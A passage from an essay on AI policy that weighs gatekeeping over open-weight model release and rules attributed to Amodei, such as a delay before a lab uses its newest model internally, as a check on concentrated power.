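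Legislators could reduce the danger by giving the decision on release to an agency the president can't easily direct, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting a block expire unless a court renews it. Advocates of open weights could reasonably insist on all three. They would still have to accept some gatekeeper, because a rule against misuse punishes only the people the police can find, and punishment after a pandemic would come too late.

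Some of Amodei's rules would limit concentrated power where open weights can't. A laboratory can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has seen it, and no rule about publishing affects that. Evaluators inside the company would at least know what it was doing. If the laboratory had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to speed up its research, its lead would also grow more slowly, and a competitor or a public project would have more time to catch up.
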